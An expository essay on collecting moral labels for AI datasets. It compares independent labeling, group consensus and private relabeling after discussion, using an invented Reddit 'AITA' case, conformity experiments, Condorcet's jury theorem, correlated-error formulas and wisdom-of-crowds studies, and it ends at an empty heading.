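# Discussion Among Annotators Versus Independent Labeling for Moral Judgments

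## Two ways to collect a moral label

A moral label is a person's verdict on a described act or situation, such as whether the act is wrong or someone is at fault. Researchers collect thousands of these labels to study moral opinion and to train and test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In most projects, annotators work alone and the researchers combine their answers, so each annotator adds a view that the others have not shaped. In a few projects, annotators discuss each case before they give or revise a label. Discussion can correct misreadings, bring up considerations that some annotators overlooked, and make people defend opinions they have never had to defend. It reliably brings labels closer together, but people disagree about whether it also makes them better.

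Much of the data comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. *Scruples* (2020), an early dataset of this kind, has 32,000 anecdotes. Commenters answer in codes, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists: YTA (the poster is in the wrong), NTA (the poster is not), ESH (everyone is), NAH (nobody is) and INFO (the post leaves out too much to judge). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) groups the first four into two verdicts, at fault (YTA or ESH) and not at fault (NTA or NAH).

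*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives the example of a post titled "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" The title is real, but the rest of the story here is invented. A woman with a good salary has refused to pay her younger brother's tuition, and her parents call her selfish. Halfway down the post, she mentions in passing that their grandmother left her money for both siblings' studies, and that she has put it towards a flat. Five raters read the post: Ruth, Omar, Lena, Piotr and Grace.

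### Five raters, three procedures

In the usual procedure each rater gives an independent label, that is, a label given before learning what any other rater thinks of the case. Ruth and Piotr answer "at fault", because of the grandmother's money. Omar has skimmed past that line. He believes the woman is declining to spend her own salary and answers "not at fault". Lena and Grace have read the line and still answer "not at fault", Lena because she thinks a dead relative's wish does not bind anyone, Grace because the brother is an adult who can borrow. The researchers now need aggregation, some rule for turning several labels into one answer or one distribution. A majority vote yields "not at fault" by three to two. (On the scale that Chen and colleagues use for controversy, the share of verdicts on the minority side, this case scores 0.4 out of a possible 0.5.)

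The same five people could instead discuss the case and settle on a single verdict, called a group label. Ruth reads the line about the grandmother aloud. Omar is taken aback and changes his mind, which shifts the majority to three to two for "at fault". Lena repeats her argument, notices that she is holding everyone up and says she can live with "at fault". Grace goes along. The group returns "at fault" with no dissent on record.

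In a third procedure, each rater writes down an independent label, discusses the case with the others, and then gives a private post-discussion label. Omar writes "at fault". Nobody persuaded Lena or Grace, and both write "not at fault".

| Rater | Independent label | Position accepted in the group | Private post-discussion label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | at fault | at fault | at fault |
| Piotr | at fault | at fault | at fault |
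| Omar | not at fault | at fault | at fault |
| Lena | not at fault | at fault | not at fault |
| Grace | not at fault | at fault | not at fault |
| Result | not at fault, 3–2 | at fault, 5–0 | at fault, 3–2 |

The majority reverses between the first column and the second, and the unanimity disappears between the second and the third. The last two columns would differ more if Omar had read the post properly the first time and had given way only to get the meeting over. The private labels in the third column would then have been three to two for "not at fault", as in the first, while the group label would still have been "at fault, 5–0". Anyone who saw only the group label could not tell these two stories apart. This also happens with real people. In an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, whose highlights appear in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian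 than one* (2021), people consented to group judgments that they did not necessarily share.

Reddit's own verdicts don't fit cleanly into any of the three columns. Commenters can read earlier comments before posting their own, so even a simple count of the forum's verdicts may partly reflect raters' influence on one another.

### Persuaded, or just going along

Omar and Lena both moved to Ruth's side, but for different reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes the two kinds of influence involved. Omar showed informational influence, which is accepting what another person conveys "as evidence about reality". Lena showed normative influence, or conformity, which is going along with what others expect in order to fit in or end a disagreement. It doesn't require a change of belief. Deutsch and Gerard point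 out that the two commonly occur together, and Grace may well have felt both.

In their experiment, students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, a task with an obvious answer. Each student answered after three other supposed participants, who all gave the same wrong answer on 24 of the 36 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors by agreeing with them. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by push-button made 5.92. Students who sat behind the same partitions but were told they were a team competing with other teams for theatre tickets made 12.47, although the lines and the false answers were the same.

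When the students wrote down their own answers before hearing the others, face-to-face errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. The effect was weaker when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial, so that nobody else could see the answer. In a label-discuss-relabel procedure, then, writing down the first label makes a rater less willing to change it. That was always helpful in this task, because the group was wrong whenever it pressed a student to change an answer. In the case of the sister and the tuition money, the same reluctance would protect Lena from the group, but it could also keep someone prouder than Omar from admitting that he had skipped a line.

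Both kinds of influence raise agreement, since Omar's change and Lena's each add one matching label. To separate the two influences, an experimenter has to compare what people say in front of others with what they say in private. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) illustrate this comparison in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* with figures from an earlier line-judging experiment. Participants went along with the false majority on 43% of the critical trials when they answered publicly and 12.5% when they answered privately, while people under no group pressure made errors 1% of the time. Subtracting these rates suggests that about 30 percentage points of the conformity were normative and about 11 were informational. The method could understate the informational share, as Sowden and colleagues also discuss, because someone who answers privately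 while everyone else speaks aloud may feel like an outsider and push back against the group.

For the five raters, the gap between the second and third columns of the table estimates how much of the group's unanimity was compliance, and the gap between the first and third estimates how much the raters were actually persuaded. The estimate of persuasion is rougher, because people also change their moral answers without any discussion.

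### Measuring agreement

Projects usually report how well their raters agree as inter-annotator agreement, a statistic of how often raters give the same label, as a rule corrected for the matches that chance alone would produce. For two raters the common choice is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), two annotators chose the same course of action in 65% of 100 moral dilemmas. Two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree about 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. When the project's three annotators judged whether the person described in each of the same dilemmas benefited, they reached 0.92 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain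 the low agreement on the moral question.

Kappa does not measure whether the shared label is right. If all five raters had overlooked the grandmother's money, they might have agreed perfectly while misreading the post. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) says more generally that agreement between raters gives no insight into the validity of the concept they are labeling. Agreement is even weaker evidence when researchers compute it after raters have seen a reference answer, and *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, warns against reading such figures as independent reliability.

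### What "better" could mean

Whether Omar's change of label improved the data depends on the target quantity, which is what the label is meant to estimate. There are three main candidates. The first is the correct answer to whether the sister is at fault. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results on majority voting, assume that such an answer exists. The second is what some population thinks of her now. The third is what that population would think on reflection, after reading the post carefully and hearing the arguments on each side.

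Present opinion and opinion after modest reflection can have different majorities. In an invented example, 55% of a country's adults would say on an ordinary reading that the sister is not at fault. This includes 20% of all adults who would miss the line about the grandmother, half of whom would change their answer if someone pointed it out. Support for "not at fault" would then fall to 45%, and the majority would say she is at fault.

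Independent labels from a large random sample would come out near 55%. Omar's mistake belongs in a survey of what people think today, because a fifth of the population would make it too, and discussion would correct it only in the sample. Private labels after a good discussion would come out nearer 45%, which is closer to considered opinion but ten points off as a measure of current opinion. The group label, with all five annotators choosing "at fault", resembles neither figure. Neither percentage settles whether the sister is at fault, since many careful readers can be wrong.

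Dataset builders have often left the target unstated. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a longstanding practice of treating raters as noisy instruments for measuring a single "ground truth" label, ideally the wider population's opinion. They argue that the practice fails to capture even that opinion, because crowdworkers are not a representative sample (in the United States, those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young) and a majority vote discards the minority's answers. Some researchers have turned to perspectivism, the view that differing labels can each be valid and belong in the dataset. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, for example, keeps the full spread of verdicts for each of its 22,451 Reddit posts. Keeping the spread helps measure present opinion, but neither it nor a discussion among the same five raters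 can add the views of people who were never asked.

Considered opinion is harder to identify, because a later answer is not always more considered. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session for up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the considerations conflicted. Some participants seemed to move towards simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but they concede that it is hard to distinguish the two from a record of choices alone.

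These results also bear on whether a label is "better" in the more modest sense of being stable, meaning that the rater would give the same answer a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* participants rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, then rated them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of them had crossed the midpoint of the scale. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found no evidence that haste explains such changes, and on the most contested scenarios the unstable answers took longer than the stable ones. People seem to change their answers because the cases are hard. Stability is a limited measure of quality in any event, since a rater who always sides with the poster is also stable.

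A label can also be better because the reasons behind it are better. Ruth and Piotr gave the same label, but Ruth may object to the sister keeping quiet about the money and Piotr to her spending it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) has annotators record both their verdicts and the moral considerations behind them, and treats the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". A discussion might improve everyone's reasons without changing any labels, and a project that stores only verdicts would then record no effect.

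The last sense, freedom from plain misreadings, is the least contested. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by real disagreement. It has groups of two or three people discuss their differing answers and write a guideline for later annotators. Omar's mistake is simpler than either, and a comprehension question asking whose money it was would have caught it without telling him what anyone else thought.

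### What counts as an error

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral label mistaken. A moral realist holds that the sister either is or is not at fault, whatever anyone thinks, so five unanimous raters can all be wrong. A constructivist holds that the correct verdict is the one a suitable process of reasoning would reach, such as reasoning among informed people looking for rules they could all accept. This view ties correctness closely to considered opinion, though an hour's talk among five tired raters may be a poor copy of that process. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues similarly suggest that when online comments are labeled for qualities such as moral outrage and respect, a "correct" label may be one that comes out of deliberation. A relativist ties correctness to the standards of a community. Lena is mistaken if she misapplies her own community's standards. But if she and Ruth come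 from communities with different ideas of what siblings owe each other, both may be right, and a discussion that brings them to agree has removed a difference that was not an error.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object that anyone who scores a model against "the" moral answer assumes both that moral realism is true and that people can find out what the moral facts are. Both assumptions are in dispute. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are true or false, and error theorists think that all of them are false. Even realists have no agreed set of correct answers, and *Position* (2026) counts the lack of shared ground truth for what people ought to do among the main gaps in testing AI systems. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that surveys supply a sociological fact about how a certain set of people answered. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*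 (2022) considers the reply that, if there are no moral facts, public opinion is the closest available measure of ethical behavior. It grants this point but objects to researchers measuring opinion and presenting it as ethics.

Omar's first label is a problem on any of these views, since he was judging a woman who had kept only her own money.

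## What theory says about independence and discussion

The best-known argument for independent labels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives in modern form. The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are independent, so that one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right grows with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a biased coin, whose favored side nearly always comes up more often over a long run of tosses.

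### From five raters to 25

If n raters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with this probability:

P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for every h from (n + 1)/2 to n

If five independent raters are each right with probability 0.7, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360 and all five with probability 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time. The majority of a large group can be reliable even if each rater is only slightly better than chance. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that the majority of 250 voters is right 62% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, and that with 10,000 such voters it is right 98% of the time.

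By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is more often wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time and the majority of 25 only about 15%, even though a label chosen by more raters looks more secure. Most raters can easily be wrong about a moral case, because a narrator who tells the story sympathetically, or mentions the awkward fact only halfway through, misleads most readers in the same direction.

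The threshold of one half applies only to questions with two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension of the theorem, by Christian List and Robert Goodin, in which the most common answer wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. On the four Reddit verdicts, a rater who picks the correct code 40% of the time and each wrong code 20% of the time meets this condition and is still useful.

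### What a group label has to beat

When five raters agree on one group label, the project gets one label instead of five independent ones. If each rater alone would be right with probability 0.7, the group label must be right more than 84% of the time to beat a majority vote of their independent labels. A discussion that raises the raters' accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore improves their individual judgment but still produces a less accurate label than the vote would have.

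With 25 raters, the comparison is stricter. Five separate groups of five, whose labels are combined by majority vote, match 25 independent raters only if each group is right about 87% of the time. If each group is right 84% of the time, the combined label is right about 97% of the time, which falls slightly short because a vote of groups ignores the size of the majority inside each group. For example, nine wrong raters can outvote 16 right ones if three of the groups each have three wrong raters.

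If raters label privately after discussion, the panel still has five votes, but the accuracy of the majority depends on how much their labels converge. Suppose discussion raises each rater's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.8. If the new labels were still independent, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time. If all five always gave the same label, it would be right 80% of the time. Intermediate cases can be modeled by having the five give one common label with probability r and label independently otherwise. The majority then still beats the 84% accuracy of five independent raters without discussion as long as r is below about 0.74. For 25 raters who all talk together, r has to stay below about 0.09. On these assumptions, a modest gain in individual accuracy outweighs a lot of convergence in a small panel but very little in a large one, because 25 independent raters are already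 so reliable.

### Raters who share their mistakes

For ratings on a scale, such as wrongness from 1 to 7, projects usually take the mean, and the cost of correlation has an exact formula. Let σ² be the variance of one rating around the value it should have, and r the correlation between any two raters' errors. The sum of n ratings contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

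Var(mean) = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n. Otherwise the bracket shows how many times larger the variance has become, and dividing n by it gives the effective number of raters, meaning the number of independent raters who would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 25 raters and r = 0.2, the effective number is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. Ten times as many raters would raise it only to 4.9. It can never exceed 5, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the mean of 25 ratings is 0.3 if they are independent and about 0.72 if r = 0.2. A project that reports 0.3 when its ratings are correlated at 0.2 greatly overstates its precision.

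The formula also leaves out any constant error that all raters share. If every rater marks every poster half a point too harshly, the average will be half a point too harsh however many raters there are. For majority votes, the correlation between pairs of raters does not fully determine how often the majority is right. That also depends on whether errors come in small clusters or whether nearly everyone goes wrong at once on a few cases.

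### Independent given the facts

Raters can agree very often and still be independent in the sense that Condorcet's jury theorem usually requires. In a trial, one competent juror's vote of "guilty" makes it more likely that another will vote "guilty" too, because both are responding to what the defendant did. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, therefore set aside the demand that opinions be unconditionally independent. The usual version of the theorem requires independence given the true state of affairs. Among posts whose author really is at fault, for instance, knowing one rater's label should not help predict another's.

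Keeping raters apart does not guarantee this. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish causal independence, where no opinion affects another, from probabilistic independence, where no opinion carries information about another. If sunshine makes jurors see the good in people, for example, then even among innocent defendants one vote of "innocent" makes a second more likely, because it suggests that the sun is out. Labeling projects have many such common causes. Every rater reads the same post, usually in the same language and perhaps with the same guidelines. Raters from one country have absorbed similar ideas about what siblings owe each other. Omar skipped the line about the grandmother because of its position on the page, which is the same for every rater.

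The obvious way to repair Condorcet's independence premise is to require that judgments be independent given all their common causes, such as the wording, the culture and the weather. This version is plausible, but it undermines his other premise, that each person is more likely than not to be right. Once we take into account that a case's key sentence is easy to miss, we can't assume that a typical reader has a better than even chance of judging the case correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

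In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann weaken the competence premise. They let a voter's chance of being right vary from case to case, and require only that it be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups are still more likely to reach the right majority verdict, but that likelihood approaches a limit below certainty. As they put it, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The limit equals the share of cases in which the evidence points most people the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way.

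In an invented example, each rater is right with probability 0.8 on five of every six posts, where the facts are plain, and with probability 0.2 on the sixth, where the facts are misleading. Each rater's average accuracy is still 0.7.

| Raters | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.7 on every post | 84% | 98% | approaches 100% |
| Right with probability 0.8 on five posts in six, 0.2 on the sixth | 79% | 83% | approaches 83% |

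The raters in the second row work without any discussion, yet the correlation between two raters' being right is about 0.24. Going from five raters to 25 raises accuracy by four percentage points, and each rater after that adds almost nothing.

Discussion looks much better against this second row than against the first. On a misleading post, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five raters has read it correctly. If that rater could always convince the others, the group would be right on about 94% of all posts, well above what any number of silent raters could reach. If the initial majority always got its way, the group would be right on 79%, the same as if the five had simply voted. The benefit of discussion therefore depends heavily on whether a lone correct reader can prove the point. Someone in Ruth's position can do so by pointing to the line about the grandmother, but a rater who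 has only weighed the sister's obligations more carefully than the others has no such evidence to show them.

Discussion need not break independence in the repaired sense either. If raters vote privately afterwards, what they heard in the discussion is one more common cause, and their votes can still be independent given everything they heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats discussion's effect on competence as the main issue. It conjectures that this effect is usually positive, but acknowledges that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

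### Following an opinion leader

Political philosophers had argued over whether discussion undermines voters' independence before Dietrich and Spiekermann. John Rawls wrote that voters are clearly not independent, since the course of discussion influences their views. Jeremy Waldron replied that discussion doesn't undermine independence unless one voter chooses an option just because another did. Estlund argues that voters can remain independent even when they defer to each other in that way.

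In his example, an opinion leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time. Each of two voters agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time. In his table of outcomes, both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. He compares this with a case in which the voters ignore the leader and are right 55% of the time. If the same held among five voters, following the leader would raise the chance that their majority is right from 59% to 68%.

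The example uses a slightly odd pattern, in which the two voters never disagree with each other when the leader is wrong, but the result changes little without it. If they decided separately after hearing the leader, with the same chances of being right as before, the correlation between them would be only about 0.01, and a majority of five would still be right 68% of the time. A very large crowd would lose more accuracy, leveling off at 90% instead of approaching 100%.

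Estlund also gives a general condition. When leader and voters are right at least half the time, following the leader does not in itself threaten independence as long as voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. To meet this condition, voters must know fairly well when to reject the leader's advice. Someone who agrees 70% of the time with a leader who is right 70% of the time, and chooses at random when to disagree, is right only 58% of the time and so falls short. A rater might meet the condition by trusting a confident colleague on questions of inheritance and ignoring him on questions of family loyalty, but not by giving way whenever he sounds sure.

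Followers who always obey such a leader are the worst case, because a thousand of them are right exactly as often as the leader is. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes that Condorcet's theorem can fail precisely when the leader's opinions are reliable. This is compatible with Estlund's position, because his condition limits how closely people follow a leader, and people have good reason to follow closely when the leader has a good record.

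### What raters can learn from each other

The simplest benefit of discussion is that it corrects raters who missed a fact, as Omar did. It can also raise considerations that a rater never thought of. For example, another rater may have been the executor of a will and know what families expect when a relative leaves money for a stated purpose.

Discussion can also expose a bad inference. Grace's reason, that the brother can borrow, would excuse his sister for not giving him her own money, but it does not show that she may keep money their grandmother left for his studies. Grace might answer this objection or change her label, but she never has to face it if she works alone.

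The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory of why she wouldn't raise it herself. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) they propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and to judge the reasons they offer. If so, people would be one-sided and easily satisfied when looking for reasons for their own view, and more exacting when hearing someone else's. A person thinking alone about a case would mostly collect support for a first impression, while in a group that disagrees, each side would argue for its own view and test the other's.

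If this is correct, asking raters who work alone to write a justification before they label may do little more than make them more confident in their first answer. The theory also predicts that discussion helps only when members disagree at the start and care more about getting the answer right than about winning. When everyone already leans the same way, nobody has a motive to look for flaws in that view, and members mostly add arguments for the side they share, which is one proposed cause of group polarization.

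Moral philosophers give discussion a different role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gives special weight to considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, informed and confident and have nothing to gain from the answer. He wants people to revise these judgments and their general principles until the two are consistent. A person can do much of that alone, and a rested rater with enough time and no stake in the case already meets several of the conditions for considered judgment. But Rawls, who denies in the same book that voters are independent, also praises the exchange of opinion because it checks people's partiality and widens their view.

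Discussion is more central for Jürgen Habermas. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, in which all may speak, nobody applies pressure and only the better argument counts. A labeling panel differs from such a discourse. Lena gave in because she was holding people up, and the people with the most at stake (the sister, the brother and their parents) did not take part. Habermas's view supports discussion among the people a norm affects.

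### What gets said and what stays unsaid

All these benefits depend on people telling each other what they know. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models discussion as an exchange of evidence, in a broad sense that includes arguments, intuitions and personal perspectives. Each piece of evidence has a value, positive if it favors one verdict and negative if it favors the other. Each person adds up the values of the pieces they hold and picks the verdict that the total favors. In discussion, each person who holds a piece shares it with some probability, and each listener absorbs it with some probability.

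In this model, an ordinary vote can go wrong because it counts a widely held piece of evidence once for every person who holds it, gives the same weight to people with strong and weak evidence, and misses conclusions that require one person to have two pieces of evidence. Suppose five raters have all noticed the same piece of evidence, worth −2, and each has also noticed a different piece worth +1. Each rater's total is −1, so all five vote for the negative verdict. But the evidence as a whole is worth −2 + 5 = +3, which favors the positive verdict. If each rater learned two of the others' private pieces of evidence, each total would rise to +1 and all five would change their votes.

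Discussion often fails to bring together information that is scattered among a group's members. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student president. In some groups, each member saw a biased part of the information, and only the group as a whole had enough to recognize the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The groups could have combined what they knew by talking, but they tended to choose the candidate who had the most support at the start, and they mostly discussed what everyone already knew. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups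 whose members each had all of it.

Part of the explanation is probability. If each person in a group of five mentions a fact they hold with probability 0.3, a fact that all five hold comes up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one holds. People also prefer to bring up facts that support the choice they already favor.

The problem is milder in moral labeling than in the students' task, because every rater has the whole post and can scroll back to check a claim. Raters still differ in what they noticed and in their own experience. As in a hidden profile, only one rater has the executor's experience, and the group may never hear about it.

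More discussion can make a group's verdict worse, even when everyone is sincere. Suppose four raters each have one private consideration worth +1, and a fifth has one worth −3. Without discussion, they vote four to one for the positive verdict, which is right because the considerations total +1. If only the fifth rater speaks and the others accept the new consideration, their totals fall to −2 and the group is unanimously wrong. If all five speak and everyone accepts every consideration, each rater's total is +1 and the group is unanimously right.

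Dietrich and Spiekermann ran simulations, mostly with nine people and five pieces of evidence, and found four kinds of situation in which discussion lowers the majority's accuracy. In the first, people start with private evidence that does not overlap. In the second, they share little but absorb nearly everything they hear. In the other two, some evidence is much easier to share, or much easier to absorb, than the rest. In all four, accuracy falls because a few pieces of evidence gain too much influence. A moral discussion could easily fall into the last two situations, since "It's her money" takes three words to say and a doubt about what the grandmother would have wanted takes several minutes to explain.

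Condorcet's theorem tacitly assumes that people have private evidence that doesn't overlap, and Dietrich and Spiekermann think this assumption has unfairly counted against discussion. In their model, discussion usually helps when people's evidence overlaps and has gaps. With five pieces of evidence of the quality they assume, even someone who had all five would be right only about 87% of the time. Without discussion, their theorem guarantees that the majority in a very large group comes close to that accuracy only if each person has more than about an 87% chance of finding each piece of evidence. With discussion, a 20% chance is enough, provided that people absorb 85% of what they hear and keep contributing as the group grows. They recommend discussions in which everyone shares substantially and no piece of evidence gets special treatment. For a labeling panel, that suggests having each rater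 read out a written list of considerations before anyone argues for a verdict.

However, the basic model leaves out conformity. Its members change their minds only when they learn something from the discussion, but Lena accepted "at fault" without learning anything. We can therefore be more confident that the model's good results apply to private labels collected after discussion than to group labels.

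### If there is no correct answer

Everything so far assumes that the majority can be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires only that some fact determine which answer is correct, and that this fact not depend on the group, its discussion or its vote. Constructivists can accept this as readily as realists, as long as the standard existed before the raters met. But if "at fault" were correct merely because the five raters agreed on it, they could not be mistaken, and a jury theorem would not apply.

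If a moral question has no correct answer, the labels estimate a population's opinion, and independence still matters as a property of sampling, because each rater is one draw from that population. A culture the raters share biases the estimate when they all come from one part of the population, such as a single online forum, but not when the whole population shares it.

If 55% of a population would answer "not at fault", the share giving that answer in a random sample of 25 independent raters has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the same 25 raters discuss the case in five groups, and all members of each group converge on one answer, the project has five observations instead of 25 and the standard error rises to about 22 points.

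Discussion also changes the opinion being measured. In the earlier example, a reminder of the grandmother's money moved opinion from 55% to 45%. Adding independent raters would not close that gap, because a larger sample only estimates the 55% more precisely. A project that wants people's considered opinion has to choose between measuring their initial opinion instead and accepting a noisier estimate of the considered one.

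Whether independent labels or labels given after discussion better estimate considered opinion depends on the number of raters. Suppose that discussion in randomly formed groups of five moves opinion, on average, to exactly the considered figure of 45%, and that private labels given afterwards have a correlation of 0.4 within a group. The effective number of raters is then n/2.6. With 25 raters, the root-mean-square error, which includes both sampling error and the gap between initial and considered opinion, is about 14 percentage points for independent labels and 16 for labels given after discussion. With 100 raters, the errors are about 11 and 8 points. The two methods break even at around 40 raters, or eight groups, and in smaller projects independent labels would be the better estimate.

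## Experiments on estimation and text labeling

Experimenters can most easily measure how social influence affects accuracy when the answer is a number they already know. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on 787 people who had guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. Stafford explains in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that the guesses scattered around the true weight, so averaging them removed much of the individual error. Later experiments tested how seeing or discussing other people's guesses affects the average.

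### Seeing other people's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each group answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for coming close. They learned nothing about the others' estimates on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on another two, and saw everyone's earlier estimates on the remaining two.

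Many students were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a few huge guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. For the murders it was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, and on that measure the first guesses averaged 174. They then used an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

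The left side is the group's collective error, and the right side is the average individual error minus the group's diversity. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the collective error is 5 squared, or 25, which equals 650 − 625. If they see each other's guesses and move to 95 and 115, both are closer to the truth, but the average is still 105 and the collective error is still 25, which now equals 125 − 100.

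This is roughly what happened in Zurich. When students saw other people's estimates, diversity fell sharply, the true value moved from the middle of the group's range towards its edge, and students grew more confident. Lorenz and colleagues argue that these three effects undermine a crowd, though none of them is a loss of accuracy in the average. The collective error even fell slightly, which they attribute to a quirk of the design, because most guesses were too low and the inflated average on the screen drew people upwards. By the identity above, individual students must have become more accurate on average, since diversity fell and the collective error did not rise. But the group became less useful to an outsider, who would see close agreement and high confidence and overestimate how much the group knew. Readers could make the same mistake when a labeling project reports inter-annotator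 agreement after discussion.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) varied whose answers participants could see. In 34 groups of 40, they estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, so everyone had equal influence. In another 13, one central person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. The remaining eight groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

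In groups whose members had equal influence, the spread of answers fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. The error of the average answer fell by 11%, from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In groups whose members revised their answers alone, that error barely changed (0.69 before and 0.68 after).

The average improved because people with worse guesses revised more. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, for an average of 150. If all three move halfway to the average, the average stays at 150. But if the person who guessed 100 doesn't revise and the others move halfway, the new guesses are 100, 155 and 170, and the average drops to about 142. In the experiment, the correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.25, after accounting for how far their first guess was from the others' average.

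In the star groups, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing a reliable person for the center would have been hard, because someone who did well on one kind of question was barely more likely to do well on another. This makes it harder to rely on the opinion leaders described in the previous section, who help only if their followers can tell when to trust them.

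### Talking in small groups

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. They asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on a number for each, and afterward each person gave a revised answer alone. The average of the groups' numbers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's initial answers, even when it included only four groups, or 20 people.

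Discussion probably corrected some of the error that most people shared. One member of a group may have a way to check a guess about the tower, such as working up from the height of an ordinary building, and can explain it to the other four. The groups never spoke to each other, so their remaining errors could partly cancel when Navajas and colleagues averaged the groups' estimates. A single conversation among all 20 people would have lost that advantage.

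| Experiment | Participants | What they exchanged | Effect on the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | 144, in groups of 12 | Numbers | Little change |
| Becker and colleagues | 1,360, in groups of 40 | Numbers | Better with equal influence; in a star, better or worse depending on the center |
| Navajas and colleagues | 5,180, some answers from groups of five | Numbers and reasons | Four groups' answers beat the average of the whole crowd |

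### Why the results differ

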